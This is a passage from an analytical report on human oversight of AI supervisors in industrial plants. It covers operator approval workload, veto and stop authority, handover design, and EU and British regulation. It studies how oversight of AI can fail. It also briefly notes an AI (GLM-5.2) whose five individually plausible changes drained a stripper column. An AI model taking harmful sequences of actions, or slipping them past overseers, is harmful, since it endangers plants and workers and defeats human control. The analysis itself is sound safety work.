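Approving an AI's proposals takes less work than deciding what to do, and a distracted operator does no harm as long as the plant can tolerate the delay. But there may be too many proposals to check. Some of the AI systems tested on simulated plants could act every five minutes, which would mean up to 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check took three minutes, the operator would spend 4.8 hours of the shift checking. Checking the proposals for two such units would take 9.6 hours, which is longer than the shift.

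Suppose one proposal in 200 is wrong. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99.5% of the time. One who checks everything will find an error about once every two shifts, after nearly ten hours of checking. Few people would keep checking under these conditions, and a manager who looks only at the approval log can't tell the two operators apart until something goes wrong.

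Approval requests also compete with alarms for operators' attention, and judging a proposal usually takes longer than reading an alarm. Both would arrive fastest during a large upset.

An operator who approves actions one at a time can also miss the danger in a sequence. An operator might well have approved all five of the changes with which GLM-5.2 drained the stripper, and would then be a weaker safeguard against the result. Bridges and colleagues do not let a plant count on an operator to correct an event that the operator's own error started, because the cause of the error, such as fatigue or missing knowledge, may still be present. By the same reasoning, a plant should not count on one person both to check an AI's proposal and to correct the result if that check fails.

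A plant can keep approval meaningful by requiring it less often. Alhazmi's AI made routine decisions every two hours, or about four per shift. An operator could also approve a plan with limits, such as "reduce the feed by up to 10% over the next hour", and let the AI act within those limits. The AI could then request approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that move the plant away from its safe state. If the log shows that operators approve most proposals within three seconds, they are probably not checking them.

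### Holding a veto

A veto demands much more of an operator's attention than approval does. An operator who has one minute to veto an action has to be available whenever the AI might act, but people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than half an hour.

Suppose operators recognise half of the bad proposals they examine. If the AI needs their approval, half of its bad proposals go through. If operators have only a veto, and they look at the right screen within the minute 70% of the time, they stop 35% of the bad proposals (0.7 × 0.5) and 65% go through.

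A longer veto window helps, but it also delays good actions. If the plant can wait fifteen minutes, it can often wait for approval. So a veto is most useful for slow upsets in which doing nothing is dangerous and the operator may be busy elsewhere. The AI should then sound an alert for each important action instead of silently adding it to a list.

When actions are easy to undo, it may be better to let the AI act at once and let the operator reverse them. This works for a changed setpoint, provided somebody checks the result before the effects spread through the plant, but not for a discarded batch or an unnecessary trip.

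### Authority only to stop

An operator who can only stop the plant needs to recognise that something is seriously wrong and take one rehearsed action, without diagnosing the fault or choosing a remedy. ONR gives the example of a crane driver. A safety case might credit the driver with responding in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already engaged in the task, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the response is always to stop.

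A control-room operator meets these conditions less often. The operator may not have been controlling the process, and a false reading can hide the danger. Stopping is also expensive, so people have a reason to wait, as the operators at Milford Haven did. Written criteria help, such as stopping if two vessel levels move away from the AI's predictions for fifteen minutes.

Even a prompt stop may not be enough if the process needs cooling afterwards. If the stop button only switches off the AI, the control loops keep running at the last setpoints the AI chose, which may be causing the problem. A plant probably needs separate commands to disconnect the AI, move the process to a safe holding state, and trigger an emergency shutdown.

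ONR wants operators to be able to start safety functions early but not to disable a safety system that is responding correctly to a real demand. The same asymmetry suits an AI supervisor. Anyone in the control room could be allowed to stop it, but restarting it during an upset would require more evidence and a second person.

### No human during the event

When harm is seconds away, only automatic equipment can respond. ONR expects automatic protection for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes. That protection does not have to use AI, and a simple trip is usually easier to test.

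People can still oversee an automatic system before and after an event. Besides real-time oversight, Gaube and colleagues describe systemic oversight, in which developers study how an AI behaves over many tasks and then retrain or redesign it, and compliance oversight, in which others enforce rules and contracts. An engineer who reviews a month of the AI's decisions can't prevent mistakes that have already happened, but has time to notice patterns that an operator approving single actions would miss, such as repeated interventions when the control loops were working adequately.

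### One operator, several units

Time budgets usually assume that the operator is free when the upset starts. HSE (2016) told engineers to consider other demands on the operator's time, which can undermine the operator's value as an independent layer of protection.

Suppose one operator watches n similar units, and each needs the operator's full attention for a share u of the time. When one unit has an upset, the chance that another is already occupying the operator is:

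1 − (1 − u)^(n − 1)

If each of ten units needs the operator for one hour a week, the chance that the operator is busy with another unit when one needs attention is about 5%. If the plant counts on the operator to respond nine times in ten, that is half of the failures it allows for, before considering any mistakes. This estimate also assumes that upsets are independent. If a power failure disturbs all ten units at once and each takes ten minutes to handle, the operator reaches the last one after an hour and a half.

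The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, publishes a user guide to a method for assessing staffing. The method tests whether a plant has enough people for its hazardous incidents, rather than for an average shift. These incidents combine high workload, stress and reliance on communication. The guide extends the method to automated plants.

At a remote site, the operator can't easily send a colleague to read a gauge. For actions that the control room directs, ONR wants the time budget to include at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself. If a technician is 40 minutes' drive away, and the call and the work take 15 minutes together, the plant has to stay safe for at least 85 minutes before the work is done.

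In one railway arrangement that Mussi and colleagues describe, an AI reschedules trains by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust priorities or delay thresholds. If each plant can reach a safe state by itself, someone responsible for several plants could similarly set the AI's limits and decide when a unit should slow down, without approving each action.

### Handing the plant over

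Every arrangement short of full autonomy depends on a person or system recognising when the AI can't handle a situation. The AI can sometimes do this itself, but a false reading may leave it confident and wrong. It may also be too cautious, as in Alhazmi's small pilot, where a strict gate left the operator to run the plant more than half the time. An operator who has been watching for hours is not reliable enough to be the only check. A separate monitor with its own sensors is a better main trigger for a handover, because it can compare the AI's predictions with what happened and order the handover regardless of the AI's own assessment.

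The operator then needs to understand the situation quickly. The handover message should cover:

- which limit the plant is approaching, and the last time to decide
- what the AI has changed, with the original values
- what the AI thinks is wrong, and which readings don't fit
- what the automatic protection has already done
- what will happen if nobody responds

This resembles the troubleshooting guides that Bridges and colleagues recommend for alarms, which cover immediate actions, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to work around it. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A handover is harder because an AI that doesn't recognise an event may have no response to suggest when it hands over.

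The AI or the monitor should therefore reduce production or put the process in a safe holding state before it calls for help, which may give the operator an hour to respond instead of ten minutes. The routine for reaching that holding state should be fixed and tested, because an AI that can no longer track the plant's condition is poorly suited to improvising one.

The plant also needs a rule for what happens when no operator responds. Suppose the plant will reach a limit in 60 minutes, parking takes 15 minutes to work, and engineers want a 10-minute margin. If nobody has taken control by minute 35, parking should start automatically. If the system detects the problem only at minute 40, it should start parking at once and inform the operator afterwards. To cancel the timer, the operator should have to choose an action or explicitly take control, not just press "acknowledge".

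If the operator doesn't respond to a handover, the worst response would be to return control to the AI by default, because the AI has already reached its limits. When a plant can't be left safely in any state without further action, as with a nuclear reactor that needs cooling, automatic equipment has to continue the essential work while the system calls a second person. Without such equipment, an unanswered handover is too dangerous, so the plant needs somebody who is already following events.

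### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but does not prescribe a degree. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use (*Article 14*, as reproduced by INNOQ). The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (*Article 14*, European Commission). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the other required abilities, which include understanding what the system can and cannot do, interpreting its output correctly and staying aware of automation bias.

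These duties fall mainly on the provider, which designs the system. Under Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. An operator who must phone a manager before switching off the AI arguably lacks that authority.

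*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules because technical standards and national arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A plant that installs an AI supervisor in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

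Plant AI can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. First, Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A nuclear power station could fall under electricity supply, but refineries and chemical works are not listed as such. Second, the European Commission explains that an AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is such a product itself, and the product requires an independent assessment. These products include pressure equipment, so an AI that protects a reactor vessel might qualify even at a chemical works.

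Both ways depend on what counts as a safety component. The European Union changed the definition in 2026 to cover components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The AI that saves steam at Yokkaichi would probably fall outside the definition, because independent equipment protects the column. The definition should cover an AI that the plant relies on to stop dangerous upsets. The classification of a platform that does both could be disputed, since the provider determines its intended purpose and has a reason to describe that purpose as efficiency.

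Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system can be high-risk even if a human is involved. For critical infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald reports that the draft excludes systems with no direct protective function from the high-risk category. A system that only summarises trends could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if operators come to depend on it.

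### The Machinery Regulation

Machines such as compressors come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. In 2026 the European Union removed AI in these machines from most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes that harmonised standards on AI in machinery are not yet available, but the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply.

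*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. This is mostly true of the manufacturer's duties. The requirements to be carried over include Article 14, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not include Article 26, which contains the AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers. Employers still have general duties to train workers and provide safe equipment, but these don't specifically address the oversight of AI.

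### Britain's goal-setting approach

Britain relies on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. According to HSE, companies must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty already applies to refineries and power stations alike, regardless of how vendors label their products. But each company must work out for itself what adequate oversight means. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI as part of its 2026/27 work.

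HSE's guidance on alarms, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, sets a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the risk of a major accident. If a company claims a larger reduction for an alarm, the sensor, alarm, operator and final equipment together count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet the standard for one. By analogy, a company claiming that its operator catches 99 of every 100 dangerous AI errors would face much more demanding checks than one claiming nine in ten.

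### Whether the law requires proof

The AI Act comes close to requiring proof that human oversight works, but doesn't quite do so. Providers of high-risk systems must produce technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including with Article 14. But the article describes what the design must enable people to do and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could document a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button without showing that operators use them in time. The 2026 amendments also state that the Act's general duty to support staff's AI literacy doesn't require a company to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

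Process-safety engineers already expect more than a written procedure and a training programme before they count on an operator to respond to an ordinary alarm. Bridges and colleagues, for example, prefer timed drills at the site. Their method is guidance rather than law, and it does not cover AI errors that trigger no alarm.

British nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring the evidence that Green wanted agencies to provide before they relied on human oversight. If a safety case relies on an operator's action, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the company to demonstrate that the action is feasible and reliable, using task analysis, simulation or observation to establish how long it takes. If the company can't support the claim, it should change the design or the way it runs the plant. In the US, Part 53 instead calls for proof that a self-reliant plant stays safe without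 the operator. Neither set of rules requires a company to measure how often operators catch an AI's mistakes, which would be close to the evidence Green wanted.
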